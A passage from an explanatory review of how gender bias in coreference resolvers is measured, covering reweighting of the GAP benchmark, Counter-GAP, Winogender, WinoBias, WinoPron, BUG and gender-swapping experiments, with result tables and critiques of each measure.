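| Masculine, four names | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Feminine, two names | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Feminine, four names | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

The random program's weighted accuracy is now 37.5% on both genders, and its ratio is 1.

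The sum of pairwise maxima is 8 for each gender, or 16 in total. Minimizing this sum rules out lopsided weights. For example, putting all the weight of the three masculine two-name snippets on one of them would raise the masculine sum from 8 to 10. But more than one set of weights can reach the minimum. Leaving every feminine weight at 1 and giving the masculine snippets weights of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 3 also satisfies the conditions and gives a total of 16.

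A resolver that gets every two-name snippet right and every four-name snippet wrong has an unweighted ratio of 0.33 but a weighted ratio of 1, because it treats men and women alike. Another resolver might get all four masculine snippets right but only two of the feminine ones, one of each length. Its ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with the weights in the table, which is still below 1 and so still shows its bias, and stays at 0.50 with the alternative weights. A weighted ratio therefore depends partly on the mix of easy and hard snippets that both genders are weighted to match, and in this method the solver sets that mix.

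### What the weights do to the simple rules

Kocijan and colleagues calculated weights that balance the number of names, weights that balance the rank of the right name, and weights that balance both. Applied to the rules that choose from the hand-marked names, they give these accuracy ratios:

| Rule | No weights | Number of names balanced | Rank balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
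| Nearest | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second nearest | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third nearest | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Balancing one property also helps slightly to balance the other, because the correct name tends to be further away when there are more names. But the ratios of 1.00 are more a check on the arithmetic than a finding. A random pick's accuracy depends only on the number of names, so it must be the same for the feminine and masculine texts once the weights have made that number equal.

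Applying the same rules is a somewhat harder test when software finds the names, because the software misses some and invents others. With two different name finders, the random program's ratio went from 0.87 and 0.91 to 0.98 and 1.02. The third-nearest rule's ratio fell from 1.59 and 1.43 to 1.12 and 1.15, which is closer to 1 but still above it. That rule is right only about 14% of the time, so a few missed names can shift its ratio considerably.

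Most weights are close to 1, but Kocijan and colleagues list nine that are larger than 4, up to 9.72, all on masculine snippets. Snippets with very many names, or with the correct name very far away, are mostly feminine, so the few masculine ones in those groups need large weights to match the total weight of the feminine ones. The nine snippets with the largest weights make up about 1% of the masculine snippets but nearly 7% of the masculine score. Fewer than 1% of all snippets get a weight of 0 and don't affect the score. Many of these are long lists of names, such as family trees and cast lists.

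Kocijan and colleagues therefore also made a trimmed version, which they recommend over the full one. It leaves out snippets with more than 15 names and those in which the right name is fifth nearest or further. They chose both limits by eye from charts of the data. The trimmed set has 1,670 snippets, 865 masculine and 805 feminine, and its ten largest weights average 3.3 instead of 6.3. However, trimming discards some of the hardest feminine snippets, so a resolver that fails mainly on those will look better than it is.

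### Sixteen resolvers rescored

If extra names and greater distances were the main reason for low ratios, weighting should bring the ratios of real resolvers close to 1 as well. Kocijan and colleagues tested this on sixteen published models, all of which had to find the names themselves. Nine are versions of BERT fine-tuned on different combinations of data. The others are:

| Resolver | Overall F1 | F1 ratio | Accuracy ratio | Weighted | Weighted, trimmed |
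|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end resolver, 2018 | 73.3% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Same, with adversarial training | 74.7% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| RefReader | 79.4% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| BERT-base | 82.4% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BERT-large | 85.6% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SpanBERT-base | 85.5% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SpanBERT-large | 87.7% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

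The end-to-end resolver is the 2018 successor to Kenton Lee and colleagues' program, and SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that was trained to fill in whole phrases as well as single words. Neither model's ratio changed by more than 0.01 in either weighted version. With the full weights, the ratio rose for two of the sixteen models, fell for eight and stayed the same to two decimal places for six. With the trimmed weights, it rose for five, fell for six and stayed the same for five, and no ratio changed by more than 0.02. The average ratio over the sixteen models was 0.96 both before and after weighting.

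The imbalance alone can produce a low ratio, as the random program shows, but it does not explain the low ratios of these resolvers. SpanBERT-large, the most accurate of them, has one of the lower ratios. Its margin of error is about 5%, so even its weighted ratio of 0.93 is unlikely to be below 1 by chance.

The weights matter a lot for the simple rules and little for the models because good resolvers depend less on position. The right name is the nearest or second nearest in about 79% of masculine snippets and 65% of feminine ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. The nearest-name rule is never right when the right name is further away. A resolver that was only 10 points less accurate on distant names would lose about 1.4 points of feminine accuracy because of this difference, enough to lower its ratio from 1 to roughly 0.98. The hand count of names also includes people of both genders.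 A random pick can wrongly match "she" to a husband's name, but a resolver that has learned to link "she" to women is unlikely to.

Kocijan and colleagues suggest that models built on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, were more affected than Transformers, but the evidence is weak. The three recurrent models changed slightly more on average, but the largest single change, from 0.93 to 0.90, was in a version of BERT. They also found no significant difference between the ratios of the end-to-end resolver and its adversarially trained version (p = 0.36).

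### Differences that nobody listed

The weights balance only the properties that someone has measured. Feminine snippets might also have longer sentences or rarer verbs, and either could make them harder. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Counter-GAP* that the gap on GAP is not a reliable measure of gender bias, because no one can tell how much of it comes from gender and how much from the rest of the passage. The paper shares three authors with the one that introduced the weights.

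Xie and colleagues collected passages from fiction with GAP's search patterns and made copies with the genders exchanged, so that each story appears with both "he" and "she". They then compared SpanBERT-large's accuracy on three sets:

| Test set | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 85.1% | 79.8% | 0.94 |
| Fiction, original passages only | 75.3% | 78.4% | 1.04 |
| Fiction, with gender-swapped copies | 77.3% | 75.4% | 0.98 |

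On the original fiction passages, the resolver does 3.2 points better on "she". Once every passage appears in both genders, it does 1.9 points better on "he", a small but statistically significant gap. The reversal suggests that the feminine passages in this fiction happened to be easier, the opposite of GAP. But with only about 500 original passages per gender, the lead for "she" has a margin of error of about 5 points and could be chance. The gap in favor of "he" is 5.3 points on GAP, compared with 1.9 on the matched fiction, so the size of the gap on GAP should not be taken as the size of the resolver's bias in general. This difference doesn't show that most of GAP's gap is spurious, because novels and encyclopedia articles differ in many other ways.

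### Which differences to remove

Controlling for a difference between texts assumes that the difference is not part of the problem. If Wikipedia's passages about women name more people because editors dwell on their families, a resolver that is less accurate when there are many names will do worse on those passages. The unweighted ratio reflects that disadvantage. The weighted ratio instead estimates whether the resolver would still do worse on "she" if the feminine and masculine passages had the same number of names and the right name were equally close to the pronoun.

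Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, discuss the same choice using the well-known case of the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether this clears the university depends on whether one accepts the choice of department as a fair reason for a different outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues call such a factor a resolving variable if gender influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. They also prove that, even once the resolving variables are named, statistics on the outcomes cannot in general determine whether the remaining influence of gender is discriminatory without assumptions about what causes what.

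According to Kocijan and colleagues, a property should be balanced if it is not specific to either gender and could affect a resolver's performance, such as the number of names. Differences that may be a sign of the bias itself should stay, such as differences in how many words are missing from a resolver's vocabulary. If developers built the vocabulary mostly from texts about men, feminine snippets will contain more unknown words, and balancing these would remove a disadvantage that the test should detect. Uneven weights could disturb such differences by accident, which is another reason to keep the weights as even as possible.

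The rule is easier to apply to vocabulary than to names and distances. A resolver may do badly on crowded passages because they are hard for any reader, or because it saw too few of them in training. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that weighting cannot distinguish these cases. They note that even the best possible model will usually score differently on two groups whose data differ, so an unequal score does not prove a fault. They recommend weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones, but warn that a poorly trained model can pass the weighted test, as the best possible model does. For example, a resolver that failed on every crowded passage, for men and women alike, would have a weighted ratio close to 1. More training on such passages would still help women more, because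 more of the feminine snippets are crowded.

Leaving differences uncontrolled can also distort a comparison. Field (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, matched articles about women and minorities with articles about people who were similar in other respects, such as occupation. Without this matching, some comparisons led to different conclusions, and some biases were hidden. On GAP, too, weighting sometimes lowers a resolver's accuracy ratio. For one version of BERT, it fell from 0.93 to 0.90, so the unweighted figure, if anything, made the resolver look fairer.

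## Tests built from matched sentences about occupations

In 2018, two teams introduced tests called Winogender and WinoBias, in which each sentence appears once with "he" and once with "she". The two versions are otherwise identical, so they cannot differ in difficulty. If a resolver resolves them differently, the reason must be gender. Both teams found that resolvers link a pronoun to an occupation more readily when the pronoun matches the gender of most people in that job. This stereotype gap can be large even in a resolver whose bias ratio is close to 1.

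### Winogender

Rudinger and colleagues modeled their sentences on Winograd schemas, test questions about pronouns that are easy for people but hard to answer from grammar or word statistics. Each sentence has a person identified by occupation, a second person and a pronoun. One begins, "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". If it continues "knew it was too late", "she" refers to the paramedic, and if it continues "was already dead", "she" refers to the passenger. Changing "she" to "he" does not change which person the pronoun refers to.

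Rudinger and colleagues wrote two such sentences for each of 60 occupations, one for each possible answer. They then varied the second person, who is either specific ("the passenger") or just "someone", and the pronoun, which is "he", "she" or "they". This makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. To check that people understand the sentences as intended, they collected ten answers per sentence from online workers. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9% matched the intended ones. The majority answer matched the intended one for all but two sentences, both with "they".

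They then tested the rule-based Stanford system, Durrett and Klein's feature-based resolver and a neural one that Clark and Manning published in 2016:

| | Rule-based | Feature-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| He-she pairs resolved differently | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| "He" linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
| "She" linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Correlation with women's share of US jobs | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
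| Correlation with women's share in Bergsma and Lin's noun list | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

For the correlations, they took the share of "she" sentences in which a resolver linked the pronoun to each occupation and subtracted the same share for "he". A positive correlation means that this difference rises with the percentage of women in the occupation. The correlation is highest between the rule-based system and the noun list, where that system looks up genders. A correlation of 0.31 across 60 occupations has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.52, so it is fairly certain to be positive, but its strength is uncertain. The resolvers also exaggerated the statistics. For example, none of them ever linked "she" to "the manager", as described earlier.

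The neural resolver's 13% looks better than it is. The occupation is the right answer in exactly half of the sentences, but the resolver chose it for 87% of masculine pronouns and 80% of feminine ones. A program that always chose the occupation would get half of the sentences right and never treat "he" and "she" differently. The neural resolver got only 46% right, so it seems to have been consistent partly because it made little use of the rest of the sentence.

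### WinoBias

Zhao and colleagues used 40 occupations, from carpenter (2% women) to secretary (95%). Each of their 3,160 sentences contains two of them, usually one held mostly by men and one held mostly by women. Half of the sentences are for development and half for testing. There are two types:

- Type 1 requires knowledge of the world. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", the physician is the one with clients.
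- Type 2 can be solved by grammar. In "The receptionist called the doctor and told him about a new patient", "him" must be the doctor, because English would use "himself" for the receptionist.

A resolver passes if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. On the test set, all three resolvers failed:

| Resolver | Type 1, pro / anti F1 | Gap | Type 2, pro / anti F1 | Gap |
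|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72.0% / 37.5% | 34.5 | 47.8% / 26.6% | 21.2 |
| Feature-based | 62.9% / 58.3% | 4.6 | 68.5% / 57.8% | 10.7 |
| Neural, 2017 | 74.9% / 47.7% | 27.2 | 88.6% / 77.3% | 11.3 |

All six gaps are statistically significant. The neural resolver's gap is less than half as large when grammar gives the answer. On anti-stereotypical Type 1 sentences, it scores 47.7%, about what it would get by picking one of the two people at random.

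The gap was about as large in the neural resolver's 2018 successor, which uses a better language model, ELMo. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, retrained the successor and tested it on WinoBias. It scored 77.8% on pro-stereotypical sentences and 48.8% on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 29.0 points. The same design had a better bias ratio on GAP than its predecessor, 0.94 compared with 0.89.

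### Comparing the stereotype gap with the ratio

The two measures combine the same scores in different ways. Suppose a test has equal numbers of sentences about doctors and nurses, each with "he" and with "she". Three invented resolvers get these percentages right:

| Resolver | Doctor, "he" | Doctor, "she" | Nurse, "he" | Nurse, "she" | Bias ratio | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
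| A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 1.00 | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 64% | 80% | 64% | 0.80 | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.78 | 20 points |

The ratio is the average of the two "she" columns divided by the average of the two "he" columns. The stereotype gap is the average for male doctors and female nurses minus the average for female doctors and male nurses. As with the invented resolvers in the first section, A has only a stereotype gap and B only an accuracy gap. Resolver C performs worse only on female doctors, which lowers its ratio and gives it a stereotype gap.

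Orgad and Belinkov point out that researchers tend to treat a bias test and its usual measure as a package, although one set of sentences can often support several measures. Winogender is an example. Rudinger and colleagues give accuracies separately for "she" and "he", and for sentences where the stereotype points to the right person and sentences where it points to the wrong one. Each of the four groups has 120 sentences, which is enough information to calculate both measures:

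| Resolver | "She", stereotype right / wrong | "He", stereotype right / wrong | Accuracy ratio | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 38.3% / 10.0% | 51.7% / 37.5% | 0.54 | 21.3 points |
| Feature-based | 50.8% / 45.8% | 61.7% / 40.0% | 0.95 | 13.3 points |
| Neural | 50.8% / 36.7% | 49.2% / 46.7% | 0.91 | 8.3 points |

The feature-based resolver has the best ratio, but the neural one has the smallest stereotype gap. The difference between their ratios comes from only a few sentences, so their order could easily be due to chance. Anyone who saw only the feature-based resolver's ratio of 0.95 would think it was near parity, but its accuracy drops by 13 points when the stereotype points to the wrong person.

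### Skew and stereotype

De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, propose a pair of measures that separate a general preference for one gender from a preference that depends on the job. They designed them for language models that fill in missing words. They hide the pronoun in a WinoBias sentence and check whether the model considers "he" or "she" more likely. They then calculate four F1 scores:

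- H_p and H_a are the scores for predicting masculine pronouns in pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.
- S_p and S_a are the scores for predicting feminine pronouns in the same two sets.

The measures are

Skew = ½ ( |H_p − S_p| + |H_a − S_a| )

Stereotype = ½ ( |H_p − H_a| + |S_p − S_a| )

Suppose half of the hidden pronouns are masculine and a model always answers "he". Its precision on masculine pronouns is 50% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 66.7% in both sets, and its F1 on feminine pronouns is 0. Its skew is therefore 66.7 and its stereotype score 0. A model that always chose the majority gender of the occupation would have a skew of 0 and a stereotype score of 100. Real models fall in between:

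| Model | "He" F1, pro / anti | "She" F1, pro / anti | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 64.9% / 67.2% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 61.2 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 69.3% / 58.0% | 31.4% / 8.2% | 43.8 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa | 62.9% / 27.0% | 69.0% / 39.3% | 9.2 | 32.8 |

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, predicts "he" almost every time, so it would look nearly unbiased on a measure of stereotypes alone. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text, has little skew but the strongest stereotypes of the three.

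De Vassimon Manela and colleagues see signs of a trade-off, since models with less skew tend to have higher stereotype scores. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that hardly ever predicts "she" cannot predict it much more often for nurses than for mechanics, so a large skew limits the stereotype score. Skew is also not a substitute for the bias ratio, which measures how well a resolver interprets a pronoun that is present. Skew measures which pronoun a model predicts when the pronoun is hidden and there is no correct answer.

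### Why passing proves little

Both teams warn that a resolver can pass their test and still be biased. Rudinger and colleagues describe Winogender as having "high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value", which means that a failure is good evidence of bias but a pass is poor evidence that the resolver is unbiased. A biased resolver can pass partly because the tests cover only stereotypes about a few dozen occupations.

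Dawkins's own test, SoWinoBias, is designed to detect a stereotype that neither of them would. Its sentences contain no gendered words, as in "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". The ELMo resolver identified the referent of "they" correctly 64.2% of the time when it was someone in a mostly female occupation and 46.8% of the time when it was someone in a mostly male one. Dawkins attributes this to a learned association between women and words about appearance. But all the adjectives in the test are associated with women, so the resolver may choose nurses over doctors as the antecedent of "they" whatever the adjective. Adding adjectives associated with men would show which explanation is right.

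A resolver can also pass because it is bad at the task, like the program that always chooses the occupation. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, therefore test for competence first. They use pairs of sentences that are identical up to the pronoun but have different antecedents, such as a counselor in one and a patient in the other. They count a failure on a pair as bias only if the resolver gets both sentences right with at least one other pronoun, since it can then evidently tell the two people apart. This excludes the program that always chooses the occupation, because it never gets both sentences right.

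Many resolvers fail the competence test. Gautam and colleagues tested nine models, and the best, a language model called FLAN-T5-xl, could tell the two people apart in 51.4% of cases, counting each pronoun separately. SpanBERT-large could do so in 41.2% of cases, and guessing would give 25%.

### Faults in the sentences

*WinoPron* is also a corrected and enlarged version of Winogender. In the original, 89 of the 120 templates use subject pronouns such as "he", 27 use possessives such as "his", and only four use object pronouns such as "him". Gautam and colleagues wrote 120 templates for each form and found that every model did worst on object pronouns. They also fixed typing errors and pairs whose two sentences differed before the pronoun. F1 was 10 points lower on average than on the original test. Some of that drop probably comes from the addition of the rare pronoun "xe", which two of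 the resolvers handle very badly.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked samples from both tests for faults of any kind. They found none in 58% of the Winogender pairs, 38% of the WinoBias pairs that can be solved using grammar and 22% of those that require world knowledge. Some faults are trivial, such as "ask" for "asked", but others affect the answer. In one WinoBias sentence, the supervisor berates the accountant for "his poor behavior", and the official answer is that "his" refers to the supervisor.

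These percentages do not mean that most of the measured bias is spurious, because a typing error or wrong label appears in both the "he" and the "she" version. A resolver that understood the sentence about the accountant would lose a point on both versions, which would lower its accuracy but not create a gap between them. Ambiguous sentences are a bigger problem, because guessing from the occupation is not clearly a mistake when the text doesn't show whom the pronoun refers to. The human answers suggest that Winogender has few of these sentences. WinoBias had no such check, as its creators wrote the sentences themselves.

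WinoBias's stereotype labels are also crude. They follow the majority gender in employment statistics, so salespeople (48% women) count as a male stereotype and editors (52%) as a female one. Few people would have a strong expectation about the gender of either. Including such occupations probably makes the measured gap smaller than it would be for nurses and carpenters alone.

Sentences can carry stereotypes besides the one about the job. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues retrained BERT on gender-balanced text and found that it chose a feminine pronoun for a guard in only one sentence: "The clerk works harder than the guard and gets more appreciation than her." They suspected that the model was reacting to the guard's apparent incompetence. To test this, they replaced every occupation with "person" and rated how competent each person seemed. The retrained model chose feminine pronouns for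 28% of the incompetent people and 14% of the competent ones. The original BERT chose them for about 16% of both groups, so not every model shows the effect. Still, a WinoBias score can reflect other associations as well as occupation.

### Small changes in wording

If a test measures a resolver's bias, changing a few irrelevant words should not affect the result much. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, rewrote the Winogender sentences in seven ways, for example by using synonyms or by adding a clause such as "who just returned from the beach". They then counted how often a model gave different answers for "he" and "she". Besides resolvers, they tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model in three sizes, by asking it whom the pronoun referred to. Four of the eight versions gave these results:

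| Version | SpanBERT resolver | UnifiedQA, small | UnifiedQA, base | UnifiedQA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| Clause after the second person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

SpanBERT's score nearly doubles when the sentences include an extra clause about the second person. The large UnifiedQA model seems slightly less biased than the base model on the original sentences but much more biased when an adjective is added to the occupation. The paper's text describes this change as a reduction in bias, but its table shows an increase. Selvam and colleagues conclude that such tests are unreliable for ranking models and suggest using more varied sentences and publishing margins of error.

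The criticism holds for small differences. SpanBERT's original score of 5.8% represents 14 of 240 pairs, and the synonyms raised it to 19 pairs, so a few sentences can change its rank. Large differences were more stable. The base and large UnifiedQA models scored higher than SpanBERT in all eight versions.

Some of the changes may also affect the bias itself. The list of adjectives includes "beautiful", "aggressive", "strong" and "weak", which have gender associations of their own. Dawkins's test depends on this kind of association. The synonyms and the clauses are better evidence because they are closer to neutral.

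Similar instability exists outside coreference. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates for four other tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. For that task, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the model favored men, women or neither.

### Occupations in real text

Zhao and colleagues describe WinoBias as an adversarial test, which shows what resolvers do when other clues are scarce. Ordinary text usually has more clues, so resolvers may rely on stereotypes less often there. To find out, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) built a corpus called BUG, described in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns that usually connect an occupation to a pronoun, as in "an officer who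 distinguished himself", and searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for matches.

The search found 108,419 sentences. Human judges checked about 1,700 of them and agreed with the automatic link in 85% of cases. A typical error is "A physician who respects her autonomy", where "her" refers to the patient. The checked sentences form a set called Gold BUG, on which SpanBERT's accuracy was 65.1%. Its accuracy was 10.2 points higher on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones and 6.0 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

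The two gaps are linked in BUG because the dataset keeps the imbalances of its sources. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by three to one, and mostly male occupations outnumber mostly female ones by two to one, so roughly 80% of the stereotypical sentences and 60% of the anti-stereotypical ones contain a masculine pronoun. A resolver that was 10 points worse on feminine pronouns but unaffected by stereotypes would still show a stereotype gap of about 2 points. Levy and colleagues also released a balanced selection of 25,844 sentences that avoids this problem, but their SpanBERT scores are for the unbalanced Gold BUG.

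BUG also lacks the main advantage of matched sentences. Its masculine and feminine examples, like GAP's, are different sentences about different people and may differ in difficulty. Levy and colleagues checked one possible difference, the average distance between the occupation and the pronoun, and found it almost the same in stereotypical sentences (6.4 words) and anti-stereotypical ones (6.3). The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes a general trade-off between templates, which give precise control but little variety, and natural text, which is realistic but may contain biases that are hard to tell apart from the model's own.

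### Comparison with human readers

People also use stereotypes when they read. Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, measured how much, using sentences from Winogender, WinoBias and BUG. They first timed each participant's normal reading speed. They then showed each sentence for only a quarter, half or three quarters of the time that the participant would normally need, removed it and asked a question such as "What is the gender of the cashier?" They compared the answers with those of two neural resolvers, SpanBERT and s2e, on the same sentences:

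| | Templates, pro / anti accuracy | BUG, pro / anti accuracy | Gap on templates | Gap on BUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 75% of reading time | 89.8% / 89.7% | 87.8% / 82.8% | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| People, 50% | 88.8% / 87.6% | 85.7% / 79.1% | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| People, 25% | 78.7% / 78.5% | 82.6% / 75.7% | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| SpanBERT | 86.5% / 73.4% | 62.2% / 60.0% | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| s2e | 91.3% / 77.7% | 61.7% / 59.3% | 13.6 | 2.4 |

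On the templates, the resolvers had gaps of about 13 points and people had almost none, but on real sentences people had the larger gaps. Lior and Stanovsky suggest that participants mastered the repetitive templates, which is plausible because they learned after every answer whether it was right. They also suggest that the resolvers' accuracy on BUG was too low for stereotypes to make much difference.

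In a second experiment, Lior and Stanovsky had participants read word by word, choosing each next word from two options, and measured how long they took to choose the pronoun. In the slowest half of responses to real sentences, participants took longer when the pronoun went against the stereotype. For templates, this delay appeared only in the slowest fifth of responses.

The contrast on templates is well supported, with almost 1,900 sentences. The contrast on BUG has weaker support, with 702 sentences. Each resolver's gap there has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the human gaps of 5 to 7 points fall within that margin. The study had only 33 participants, recruited online. It also doesn't establish that people become more biased under time pressure, since the gap on BUG rose by only 1.9 points and the gap on templates did not rise steadily.

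SpanBERT has a gap of 6.0 points on BUG, while Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 13.5 points for an older resolver on WinoBias. The difference probably comes mostly from the test sentences, because SpanBERT itself has a gap of 13.1 points on templates. Levy and colleagues, who made the comparison, had suggested that SpanBERT's larger size might be the reason.

Lior and Stanovsky conclude that the resolvers' bias resembles the judgments of hurried readers. That resemblance, if real, would not make the bias acceptable. Rudinger and colleagues regard human performance as a minimum standard of fairness for resolvers, because people's judgments are biased too.

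## Experiments that swap genders or change the training data

Researchers can test whether gender affects a resolver by changing only the genders in a text, and whether training data causes a bias by changing the data, retraining the resolver and measuring again. Zhao and colleagues did both. When they reversed the genders in OntoNotes, the scores of two resolvers fell by one point or less. When they changed the neural resolver's training text and word vectors, its stereotype gap on the harder WinoBias sentences fell from 27.2 points to 2.1.

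### Reversing the genders in OntoNotes

OntoNotes has too few documents about women to make a separate test set, so Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders throughout its development set. They replaced names with codes, so that "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2". Online workers then rewrote gendered phrases for the other gender, and a program extracted word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" from the rewritten phrases. The program replaced every matching word in the corpus, using parts of speech to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

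The neural resolver's F1 fell from 66.4% to 65.9%, which was not significant, and the feature-based resolver's fell from 61.3% to 60.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that resolvers often don't rely on gender when a text contains enough other clues, but WinoBias removes most of those clues.

The overall score also dilutes any effect, because it covers companies, places and repeated names as well as pronouns. Suppose gendered pronouns make up 10% of the score and a resolver does 10 points worse on "she" than on "he". The reversal raises the feminine share of these pronouns from about 20% to about 80%, so the average for gendered pronouns falls by 6 points, but the overall score falls by only 0.6. Stereotypes about jobs would affect even fewer links. If 1% of the score depended on them and the reversal turned every such case from pro-stereotypical to anti-stereotypical, a 27-point gap between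 the two types would lower the overall score by less than 0.3 points.

The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the resolvers treat men and women alike. Scores for the pronouns alone would have been more informative. Zhao and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the bias because the swapping program makes mistakes. But those mistakes would make the reversed text harder to resolve, which would exaggerate the drop.

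### False sentences and anonymous names

Swapping genders can make text false or strange, so Kocijan and colleagues left GAP's genders unchanged. A resolver might make errors for reasons unrelated to bias when a text gives a historical figure the wrong gender.

Fiction mentions fewer real people, but swapping its genders well is still hard. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, reversed the genders in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. A simple program turned "manor" into "womanor". ChatGPT changed a dog's gender but did not change "a Finnish woman" who cooked breakfast. Draelos eventually used a list of more than 930 word replacements, with a language model only to choose between forms such as "him" and "his", and still had to edit about 15 sentences in the first novel and 38 in the second by hand. One of these sentences described a man with shaving lather on his cheekbone.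 After the man became a woman, Draelos moved the lather to her ankle.

Anonymizing names before swapping genders prevents conflicts between names and pronouns. "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house", which does not contradict anything a resolver may have learned about John. Anonymization does not help with a sentence about giving birth, and it also removes any bias that depends on names. Resolvers have to be retrained on the anonymized text, which lowered the neural resolver's F1 on OntoNotes from 67.7% to 66.4%.

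A less drastic method is to replace names with familiar ones instead of codes. *Anonymized BERT* (Liu, 2019) describes an entry that came seventh in the GAP competition and replaced the two candidates with pairs such as Alice and Kate or John and Michael, in both training and testing. This lowered the log loss of its main component from 0.347 to 0.305. The complete system still did better on masculine snippets, where its loss on GAP was 0.93 times the feminine loss. Unusual names therefore cannot explain the whole difference, but wrong labels might, because Liu scored the system against GAP's original labels, which contain more errors in the feminine half. Liu gives no scores by gender for the version with the original names, so it is unclear whether the replacement narrowed the gap.

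### How Counter-GAP matches natural passages

Xie and colleagues kept the names but avoided most real people by using novels. They searched 1,575 books for passages of up to five sentences that fit GAP's patterns and name exactly two men and two women. A program then made three more versions of each passage by exchanging the names and, in two of them, the gendered words as well. In one passage, Tom tries to talk to Julia, who prefers Herbert's company:

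| Version | Who tries to talk to whom | Who gets the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tom to Julia | Herbert |
| Names exchanged within each gender | Herbert to Maria | Tom |
| Genders swapped | Maria to Herbert | Julia |
| Genders swapped, other names | Julia to Tom | Maria |

Three people labeled each version. Xie and colleagues kept a group of four versions only if the majority chose the same role in all four, and they removed passages that contradicted common knowledge or mentioned real people. This left 1,002 groups, or 4,008 passages. Resolvers' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between the swapped versions and those with the original gender, so the swapping does not seem to have made the text harder.

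The measure is designed to catch biases that cancel out. If a resolver gets only the masculine versions of one passage right and only the feminine versions of another, its accuracy is 50% on both genders, yet gender decided every answer. Xie and colleagues therefore compare answers within each group:

- I_across is the share of pairs with different genders in which the resolver gets one version right and the other wrong.
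- I_within is the same share for pairs with the same gender, which differ only in who has which name.
- ΔI = I_across − I_within

Subtracting I_within removes the instability that comes from changing names. The possible results for a group with at least one right and one wrong answer are:

| Right answers for one gender | Right answers for the other | I_across | I_within | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
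| 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 100% | −50 points |

ΔI can also miss a bias. A resolver that got both masculine versions and one feminine version right in every group would have an accuracy of 100% on masculine versions and 50% on feminine ones, but its ΔI would be 0. ΔI should therefore be read together with the accuracy for each gender.

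### What Counter-GAP finds

Xie and colleagues trained four resolvers on OntoNotes and tested them without giving them the candidate names. The GAP ratios in this table are the unweighted accuracy ratios that Kocijan and colleagues measured for other copies of the same designs:

| Resolver | GAP, accuracy ratio | Counter-GAP, masculine / feminine accuracy | Counter-GAP, accuracy ratio | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
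| BERT-base | 0.97 | 63.1% / 59.5% | 0.94 | 4.8 points |
| BERT-large | 0.96 | 72.6% / 72.1% | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| SpanBERT-base | 0.95 | 71.4% / 69.1% | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.94 | 77.3% / 75.4% | 0.98 | 1.5 |

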